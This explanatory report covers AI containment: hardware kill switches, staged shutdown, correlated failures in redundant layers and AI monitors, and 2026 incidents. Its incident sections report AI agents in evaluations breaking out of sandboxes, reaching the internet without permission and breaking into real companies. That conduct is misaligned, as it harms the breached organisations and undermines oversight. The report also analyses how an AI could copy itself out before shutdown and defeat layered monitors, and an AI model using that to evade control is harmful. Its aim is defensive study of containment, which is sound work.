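Some designs slow a chip down instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a set amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance.

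Two designs from Princeton would respond much faster than an expiring licence. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, presents a circuit that disables or slows a graphics processor when a trusted outside monitor sends an authenticated signal. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) tested ways of slowing a simulated Nvidia A100 by restricting its memory system. Reducing a single resource to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80%.

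| Design | Time to take effect | Added hardware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's licences | Up to the length of the licence, perhaps days | About 0.5% of the chip | Paper design |
| Forzani's kill switch | About 1,376 clock cycles to check the signal | Under a millionth of the chip's area | Circuit design checked on two graphics processor designs |
| Ma and Forzani's throttle | 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles | Fewer than about 10,000 one-bit memory cells | Simulation |

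On a chip that runs at a billion cycles per second, 80,000 cycles take less than a tenth of a millisecond. Detecting the problem and deciding what to do would take far longer, so the hardware's speed would matter little unless the decision were automatic too.

Ma and Forzani object to switching off whole chips because this disrupts other work and creates a single point of failure. Slowing the AI down seems a sensible response to an uncertain alarm because it gives people time to investigate. At a fifth of its normal speed, an AI would need five hours to do an hour's work. A slowdown would be little use if the AI were one short step from doing serious harm.

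All three designs need new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor that controls an AI chip from outside, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

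### Copies that have already left

A Guillotine site can be in perfect order and still fail to stop an AI that has copies elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues think pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an AI can re-establish itself on other machines before people detect the problem and order a shutdown. For a site where the AI has just begun to copy itself, the condition for success is roughly

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(disconnect) < *t*(copy)

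A 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. If the AI had a connection that fast and somewhere to copy itself, OpenAI's 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm would be too long. It would be safer to go to Guillotine's level 3, which closes the outgoing connections, as soon as the alarm sounded, and then take time to decide about anything more drastic.

The operator could also keep outgoing connections slow all the time. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the data that flows in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can send text replies but cannot efficiently join other sites in training a model. The same limit would slow any attempt to copy a model out of the data centre. At 10 megabits per second, sending 2 terabytes would take about 18.5 days. The restriction would be harder to accept for a model that produces video or moves large files for its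 users.

### False alarms and drills

Moving to level 6 by mistake would destroy a data centre, not just interrupt a service as level 3 does. Suppose the site is worth $10 billion and every alarm leads to a vote on destroying it. Even if the probability of a false alarm leading to destruction is only 0.00003, the expected loss is about $300,000 per false alarm, or nearly $16 million a year if there is one a week. The administrators could avoid most of this loss by considering destruction only after level 4 had failed. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might ignore or disable alarms that kept going off for no reason, and this change would not stop staff from doing the same.

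Mickens and colleagues want regulations to require in-person inspections, modelled partly on those for nuclear weapons treaties. The inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the hardware and that the means of cutting the cables and destroying the site still worked. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have done so and have lost access. The drill should include agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group will do.

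Staff could rehearse levels 2 to 4 on a working site, though this would cause some interruptions. Showing that the failure rate is below about one in a hundred takes 300 straight successes. With monthly drills, that would take one site 25 years, or ten sites with the same equipment two and a half. Staff could not build such a record for level 6, because engineers can test a flood valve but cannot repeatedly flood a working data centre to see whether every rack is destroyed.

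### What exists by late 2026

Nobody appears to have built or tested a complete Guillotine. Mickens and colleagues report no prototype and acknowledge that they are speculating about an AI more capable than any that existed when they wrote. Ansari considers off-switches built into chips plausible but says they have no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The idea of having several governments jointly approve large training runs, using cryptographic keys, is even less developed.

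Companies sell narrower products. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft has an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials it needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September 2026, and IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* describes it as hardware-level protection meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that exceed their limits. These products might perform some of the functions of Guillotine's lower levels, but neither description mentions disconnecting a building's cables.

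Level 4 would be the easiest of the physical levels to build. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants already have automatic emergency shutdown systems. A data-centre operator could install remotely controlled power and network switches with a heartbeat signal, without Guillotine's special processors or any means of burning the building down. The AI would have a better chance of interfering with the supervising software without those processors, so the switches and their controls would need wiring that the AI's machines could not reach.

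## The 1986 experiment on whether diverse programs fail together

A small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of adding layers, whether the layers are programs, power supplies or the administrators who vote on a Guillotine shutdown. Suppose an AI has to get past three layers, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from an event that disables all three at once, such as the theft of a password that opens them all. If *p* is the failure rate of one layer and *b* is the shared portion of its failures, the chance of losing all three is

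*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)³

For *p* = 1% and *b* = 5%, the probability that all three layers fail together is about 0.0005, or once in 2,000 demands. That is about 500 times as often as with independent layers. Nearly all of this probability comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of layers, so adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely reduce it. Even if only one failure in a thousand were shared, the three layers would fail together about 11 times as often as they would if they were independent.

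The 5% is an invented figure, and engineers need to know how large the shared portion is in real systems. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of this in software, which compared 27 programs for the same task.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers had hoped that N-version programming would make software more reliable. Separate teams write several versions of a program, which run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its wing flaps and slats. Swedish railways used two in the Gothenburg area, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

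Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other but let them choose their own methods. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and checked their answers against those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. For each input, a program had to produce 241 results, and one wrong result counted as a failure.

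Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight of the 27 failed.

To see whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson calculated how often independent programs with the same individual failure rates would fail together. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

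*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

If *P*₀ is the chance that no program fails on an input and *P*₁ the chance that exactly one fails, the chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. If the programs failed independently, there would be about 126 joint failures over a million inputs. The experiment found about ten times as many. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

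About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible cases when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. One program failed 37 times because of that omission, and each time another program with the same fault failed too. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teachers are unlikely to explain them.

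Voting still made failures about 18 times less frequent on average. A single program failed with an average probability of 0.0007, and a majority vote of three failed with an average probability of 0.00004. If the three programs had failed independently at that average single-program rate, the vote would have failed with a probability of about 0.0000015, so the actual failure rate was about 27 times higher than independence would predict. These are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

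### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested casual classroom work rather than their method. They criticised the short specification, the small number of acceptance tests and the lack of rules for the programmers. They also said that their own study of six programs had found few identical faults.

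Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had never tested for independence. It had counted identical faults, but two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. The supposedly casual programs had a lower failure rate than any published from the UCLA experiments, although one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. The specification was intentionally short, which left the students free to choose their own algorithms, whereas UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of them and so made the programs more alike.

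The reply is most persuasive when it discusses a later NASA-led study, in which four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. That group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss. The programs in the 1986 experiment were a few hundred lines long, and nearly all the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson mention one participant with more than ten years' experience whose program failed on the same inputs as a novice's, but that is a single case. They claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had set, and advised caution elsewhere.

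### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a general reason to expect such results, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let *θ*(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

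*P*(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

E stands for the average and Var for the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The first term is the estimate for independent programs. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, which hardly ever happens in practice, so programs by people who never spoke to each other will still fail together more often than that estimate. If one program has failed, the input was probably hard, which makes it more likely that the other has failed too.

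Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up task that has only five possible inputs. A program fails on 0.58% of demands on average, so two programs that failed independently would both fail on about 0.0034%. In the example, both fail on 0.37%, more than 100 times as many. Almost all of these joint failures come from two rare inputs, on which 60% and 70% of programs fail.

Engineers therefore cannot calculate the reliability of combined layers from tests of each layer alone. If the layers were guaranteed to fail independently, 300 straight successes for each of three layers would be enough to claim a combined failure rate of one in a million. Without that guarantee, engineers would have to test the three together about three million times to make the same claim. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*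 that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

Testing may make the layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each program more reliable while reducing the diversity between them. If a company tested all its containment layers against the same list of known attacks, the layers might all remain vulnerable to the attacks missing from that list.

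### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a manager makes them use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, *θ*_A and *θ*_B, and the formula becomes

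*P*(both fail) = E[*θ*_A] · E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. So two programs could, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

A more likely outcome is a partial improvement. Suppose programs fail on only two kinds of input, each making up 1% of all inputs. Half of the programs written with method A and a tenth of those written with method B fail on any input of the first kind, and these proportions are reversed for the second kind. Programs written with either method then fail on an average of 0.6% of inputs. Two A programs fail together on an average of 0.26% of inputs, but an A and a B fail together on only 0.1%. Mixing the methods removes more than half of the joint failures, but the remaining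 rate is still about 28 times the 0.0036% expected if failures were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that a very different method may be a bad choice if its programs are much less reliable, because pairing one program from each method could then do worse than using two programs written with the better method.

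### The flooding at Fukushima Daiichi

Physical equipment can share weaknesses in the same way. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators, at least two for each of its six reactors. When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power, the generators started automatically and the emergency cooling worked, according to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. Then the tsunami flooded generators, electrical equipment and the seawater pumps used for cooling. Some batteries flooded and others ran down, so staff also lost instruments and controls.

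Only one of the 13 generators remained usable. If each had failed independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of losing 12 would have been less than one in a billion billion. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, attributed the loss of one emergency power system at Unit 1 to the flooding because the voltage disappeared at roughly the time the water reached the turbine building.

Ten of the generators stood in basements and relied on seawater pumps at the shore. According to TEPCO, the pumps were 4 metres above its reference sea level and the tsunami was about 13 metres high. Adding more generators of this type in the same basements would not have helped.

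The other three generators were air-cooled and needed no seawater. Unit 2's stood on the ground floor of a separate building, but its switchgear was in the basement, and the flooding there made the generator useless. At Unit 6, an air-cooled generator and its switchgear survived. According to a Wikipedia passage quoted in the online discussion *Fukushima*, on 17 March operators were going to use it to run pumps at Unit 5 as well.

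Unit 6 had other advantages besides air cooling. The ground there was 3 metres higher than at Units 1 to 4, and the water was less than 1.5 metres deep, compared with up to 5.5 metres around those four. Reactors 5 and 6 had also been off for months, so they produced less heat. The comparison with Unit 2 suggests that a different type of generator helps only if everything it depends on is also out of the water's reach.

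### Do different AI models make the same errors?

A developer might ask several AI models to monitor another AI, hoping that one would notice what the others missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on whether this would work. It measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. In a set of 71 models, such pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

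Models from the same company agreed more than others. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the best model from each of three companies may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. An AI monitor might approve a harmful action for a similar reason.

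Two papers suggest that language models also tend to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

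None of these researchers tested whether models overlook the same sabotage, and GPT-4o is now old. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who got a question wrong might also agree more often than random guessers would. The results are a good reason not to assume independence, but we can't use them to estimate *b* for a set of AI monitors.

At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions. A lawyer cannot use that without knowing which answer is correct, but an operator can pause an AI whenever any monitor flags a problem and check afterwards whether the flag was correct. This uses the diversity that a majority vote discards, but it also causes more unnecessary pauses.

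Shared errors may also matter for software that AI writes. *Reliability via N-version programming? (2026)* reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program because AI has made each one so easy to produce. If the models have learned the same errors, their programs may well have the same faults.

### When the threat looks for the weakness

Knight and Leveson used random inputs, and a tsunami hits switchgear only by chance. A rogue AI could search for inputs that defeat several layers at once. A flaw triggered by one input in a million causes, on average, one failure per million random inputs, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time.

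In the five-input example, two programs fail together on 0.37% of random demands. If an attacker always chose the hardest input, the average rate would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. For a particular pair that shares a failing input, the rate would be 100% if the attacker chose that input. Failure rates measured under random faults therefore understate how often programs would fail together under attack, possibly by a very large factor.

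Diversity still helps because the attacker has to find several weaknesses instead of one. How much it helps depends on whether the attacker can work on the layers one at a time. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past any given layer. An AI that has to beat three independent layers in a single attempt, and learns nothing from its failures, needs about a million attempts on average. If it can keep its position after beating each layer, it needs about 300, or 100 per layer. Operators can make the attack harder by limiting the number of attempts, not revealing which layer blocked one, and disconnecting the AI after the first attempt they detect.

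The best layer against an adversary is probably one that works on a different physical principle and takes no input from the AI. A program that inspects messages has to read what the AI writes, so the AI can search for a message that the program mishandles. An unplugged cable carries no messages at all, and hardware that caps the speed of outgoing data has a similar advantage, provided nobody can change the cap over the network.

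Separate operating systems, passwords, suppliers and staff are also worth having, since one stolen credential or careless contractor can otherwise open every layer. A second AI model that repeats the first one's check adds the least protection, especially if both were trained on similar data.

Littlewood and colleagues caution that different sensors and switches reduce shared hardware failures but do not guarantee that the software behind them fails independently. Knight and Leveson recommended that software engineers copy hardware designers, who look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them. For a containment system, that would mean listing what each layer needs to act, including its power, alarms, passwords and people, and separating anything that appears on more than one list.

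## How often layered containment has failed in laboratories and AI tests

Knight and Leveson could calculate failure rates because they knew how many inputs their programs had handled correctly. Outside experiments, people tend to record failures but not successes. High-security biological laboratories have the longest history of keeping something dangerous behind several barriers, and one of their best-documented failures happened in southern England in 2007.

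### The leak at Pirbright

Two neighbouring organisations at Pirbright, in Surrey, were the only ones in the UK permitted to work with live foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle and other livestock. The Institute for Animal Health (IAH), a research laboratory, mostly handled small amounts, while Merial, a vaccine company, grew the virus in batches of 6,000 litres. In August 2007 the disease broke out on nearby farms. In *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) had very little doubt that the virus came from the site. Both organisations had been using the same strain, which scientists did not think was circulating in nature.

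The site had many barriers against an escape through the air or on a person. The laboratories kept their air pressure below that outside, so that air would flow inwards through any gap, and filtered the air they released. Staff changed clothes and showered before leaving, and had to stay away from farms for a set period. A fence with razor wire and intruder detectors surrounded the site. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found no defects in the main safety features of either laboratory.

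The virus most likely got out through the drains. Each organisation disinfected its own liquid waste with chemicals, and pipes then carried it to a shared plant for a second treatment with caustic soda. The first treatment should have worked well on IAH's small quantities. Spratt was not convinced that it worked on Merial's, and Merial's site director agreed that live virus was probably entering the pipes. That was safe only if the pipes did not leak, so government inspectors counted them as part of the highest level of containment. But the pipes were old, nobody seems to have inspected them thoroughly and regularly, and they very probably leaked waste before it reached the second treatment.

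HSE thought it likely that waste water containing live virus had contaminated the soil, according to VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007). Heavy rain had fallen in July, and contractors' vehicles may have carried the virus from the site to the first farm. Spratt stressed that nobody had proved this. Genetic tests could not show which organisation was the source, because the outbreak virus differed from Merial's at five positions and from IAH's at six.

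The pipes leaked, and responsibility for them also had gaps. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), Merial had met its duty to treat its waste before sending it on, and relied on IAH's plant to complete the treatment. IAH's safety officer apparently did not know that live virus was coming down the line. Both organisations had talked to Defra, the agriculture ministry, for several years about replacing the pipes, but the work was never funded. Defra also licensed and inspected the site while paying for about 65% of IAH's work, which Spratt thought people could see as a conflict of interest.

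By the end of August the disease had reached two farms. The authorities killed hundreds of animals and restricted the movement of livestock, according to The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth*. The government later accepted every recommendation addressed to it, according to the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Written Evidence*. Containment failed between two treatments, where one organisation's responsibility ended and another's began, so a better air filter or a higher fence would not have prevented the outbreak.

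### Counting laboratory accidents

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, including both staff infections and pathogen escapes. Staff procedural errors contributed to 69.3% of them. Six documented escapes of the SARS virus came from three laboratories, four of them from the same one. Training and experience do not eliminate the risk. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, most of them in highly educated people with years of experience.

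US laboratories sent the government 639 reports of possible releases of dangerous pathogens and toxins between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of the reports involved an infection, and none of the infected people died or infected anyone else.

To turn such counts into a rate, one has to divide them by the time people spent exposed to the hazard:

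rate = incidents / hours of exposure

The US figures come closest to allowing this, because 10,639 workers were approved to handle these pathogens and toxins in 2010. If the number had been the same in all seven years, there would have been one infection per 6,800 worker-years or so. But an approved worker might be in the laboratory every day or one morning a month. At an average of 1,500 hours a year, the rate would be one infection in about 10 million hours. At 150 hours a year, it would be one in about 1 million hours.

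Comparisons between laboratories have the same problem. In the 2000–2021 study, pathogens in the second-highest risk group accounted for 75% of the escapes and those in the highest group for only 6.6%, but around 2010 the world had only 38 laboratories at the highest security level, compared with several thousand one level down. If there were 3,000 at the lower level, and each group of pathogens escaped only from its own level of laboratory, the most secure laboratories would have had about seven times as many escapes each. Neither the percentages nor this calculation can reliably show which level is safer.

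The counts are also incomplete. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that none of the earlier lists included every event, partly because they relied on laboratories to report themselves. A laboratory that reports every spill looks worse on such a list than one that hides its spills.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Most publicly reported AI containment failures of 2026 happened during tests of hacking ability, in which a developer or contractor asks a model to break into a simulated computer network.

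In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into three organisations since April, in one case reaching several hundred rows of live data. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

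OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further cases in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. One of its models broke into a real website during a contractor's test, and another used outside services without permission in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with no known harm. In September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet and sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had disrupted an Australian government website earlier in the year.

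Some headlines about an escaped AI do not describe a breach. Miner's (2026) overview of 30 November, *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines into four kinds. One was a controlled study by Anthropic, and he blames the surrounding infrastructure for the other three. By May, the non-profit METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count is broader than containment failures because it includes faked results as well as escapes from test environments.

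### How long discovery took

| Incident | Stated cause | Who noticed | From event to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Agents got past the barriers | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Two days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI | Three days for Hugging Face, two for OpenAI |
| Anthropic models, from April | Misconfiguration | Anthropic, in old records | About three to four months for the earliest | Six days |
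| OpenAI model in a contractor's test, May | Misconfiguration | The contractor | Two to three months | Six days |
| Meta model, May | Same fault, according to the contractor | The contractor | Two to three months | One to two weeks |
| Google model, May | Same fault, according to the contractor | The contractor | Two to three months | About seven weeks |
| OpenAI and another developer's models at AISI, July | Unclear limits on internet use | AISI's monitoring | Up to three days | Seven days |
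| OpenAI agent in training, September | Gap in the isolation | OpenAI's monitoring | Staff acknowledged the alert within three minutes | Under a week |

Containment failures were discovered within days when somebody was watching at the time, but otherwise took months to discover. Victims could not be relied on to notice. Hugging Face caught its intruder and cut off access on 13 July, as Dubach notes, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

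One company's disclosure helped others find their own cases. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two days after that, Anthropic began searching its old records. It alerted the contractor on 27 July, and the contractor alerted OpenAI on 29 July. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the May breaches might have stayed hidden much longer.

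An alarm also fails if the person who receives it misjudges it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, and an internal team saw such access within days. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let testing resume. The leaders handling that incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached another company.

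### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, ran the test environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases and in one of the OpenAI cases, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). After Google's disclosure, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers came from the same issue. Because all four relied on the same contractor's barrier, their disclosures are not independent evidence of how often containment fails.

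*Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website. The environment had a working internet connection, and in a few runs models attacked the real site. Irregular says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Anthropic's account supports him, since its three incidents occurred in different scenarios and the matching name explains only one of them. All three shared the open connection. Someone estimating how often a supplier leaves such a connection open should probably count one failure, but someone estimating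 the harm has to count every organisation that a model broke into.

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Its instructions told the models they had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Merial and IAH had a similar problem at Pirbright, where the safety of one organisation's work depended on a barrier the other maintained.

Constantin argues that a single misconfigured test environment is evidence of how suppliers were managed, not of what the models can do. That is fair for the breaches in Irregular's tests, but it does not apply to the Hugging Face incident, where the agents overcame barriers that OpenAI had tested, or to the September escape, which also happened on OpenAI's own systems.

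### Breaches per run

Unlike most laboratories, AI developers can go back and count the uneventful runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found six that ended in a breach, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts its own figure at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

An operator whose safeguard has never failed would need about 70,500 runs without a breach to show, by the 3/*n* rule, that the breach rate was no worse than Anthropic's. A rehearsal of 300 runs would have had only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If the runs were independent, a developer would have an even chance of at least one breach after about 16,300 runs, and large developers run far more tests than that.

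The failure rate depends heavily on what material is counted. The first review found three cases, or one per 47,000 runs. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases, all in tests built by the same contractor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is one case per 120 million transcripts, a rate about 2,600 times lower. The rate fell because the second search covered far more material, so the drop does not measure an improvement in containment.

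These figures measure how often a model got through a gap, not how often the barrier was missing. The internet connection was presumably open in every run of the faulty scenario, but models rarely used it. In the Claude runs with the matching name, the model looked outside after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. OpenAI found a similar pattern in the test behind the Hugging Face breach. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. A harder test or a more persistent model could therefore produce many more breaches through the same gap.

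The 2026 cases show that AI containment fails in practice, often through ordinary mistakes, but they do not establish a failure rate for future systems. Nobody has published the total number of comparable AI runs across all developers, and Irregular has not said how many incidents occurred in its own tests.

### Pauses, repairs and outside checks

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI began stopping the test behind the Hugging Face breach on 19 July. It then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. AISI stopped its tests and contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it. Irregular disabled the faulty test and has since cut off internet access for all the models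 it tests, according to an unnamed source quoted by Semafor.

Some of the repairs involve turning on safeguards that already existed. Developers remove many of a model's usual restrictions during these tests to measure its full abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had been testing their least familiar models with the fewest layers of containment in place. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the breaches. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not applied them to this test. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in training or tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and it concerns the monitors in place in August, not those in July.

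Outsiders have checked only part of this. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack and gave the investigators a few days in its offices. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the AI models helping with the analysis were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts. AISI published the number and timing of its incidents and promised an independent review. Woodward complained that outsiders could not test any of the claims in Irregular's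 post.

These reviews examine what went wrong but don't test the repairs. OpenAI's repairs were tested by accident in September, when the agent in training reached the internet. The monitor raised an alert, and a staff member acknowledged it within three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. Either staff missed OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, or nobody had classed this alert as severe enough for the limit to apply. OpenAI then paused training with tools for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap, and said it would not resume training the model involved. There is no sign that the agent tried to copy itself, but two hours would have been plenty of time to do so on a fast connection.

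## RAND's proposal to harden infrastructure against a superintelligence

OpenAI's escaped agent kept running for two hours in September 2026. A far more capable AI might have attacked a power grid or a water system in that time. In two 2025 papers, researchers at RAND considered how people could protect such targets even from a superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at almost every mental task. Geist and Moon's *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* looks for limits that apply to any machine, however intelligent. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defences on those limits, so defenders don't have to outwit the AI.

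### From physical limits to defences

Vermeer and Heitzenrater start from the claim that no amount of intelligence removes every obstacle. They look for obstacles in the resources that computing requires, in information theory and in the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes another limit, on prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, and no instrument can remove uncertainty at the scale of atoms. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. An AI planning a takeover would face some such uncertainty, although it could adjust its plan as events unfolded.

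Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat such limits as primitives, the security engineer's term for the building blocks of a defence. A protocol sets out how people and machines use the primitives, practices keep the protocol workable from day to day, and a threat model states what the attacker can do. If the primitives work, the AI has to replace attacks that are certain to work with ones that may fail, such as persuading a guard. A failed attempt can expose the AI and give people time to respond. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore aim for "deliberate cost imposition" rather than invulnerability, and call their argument a hypothesis that researchers still have to test.

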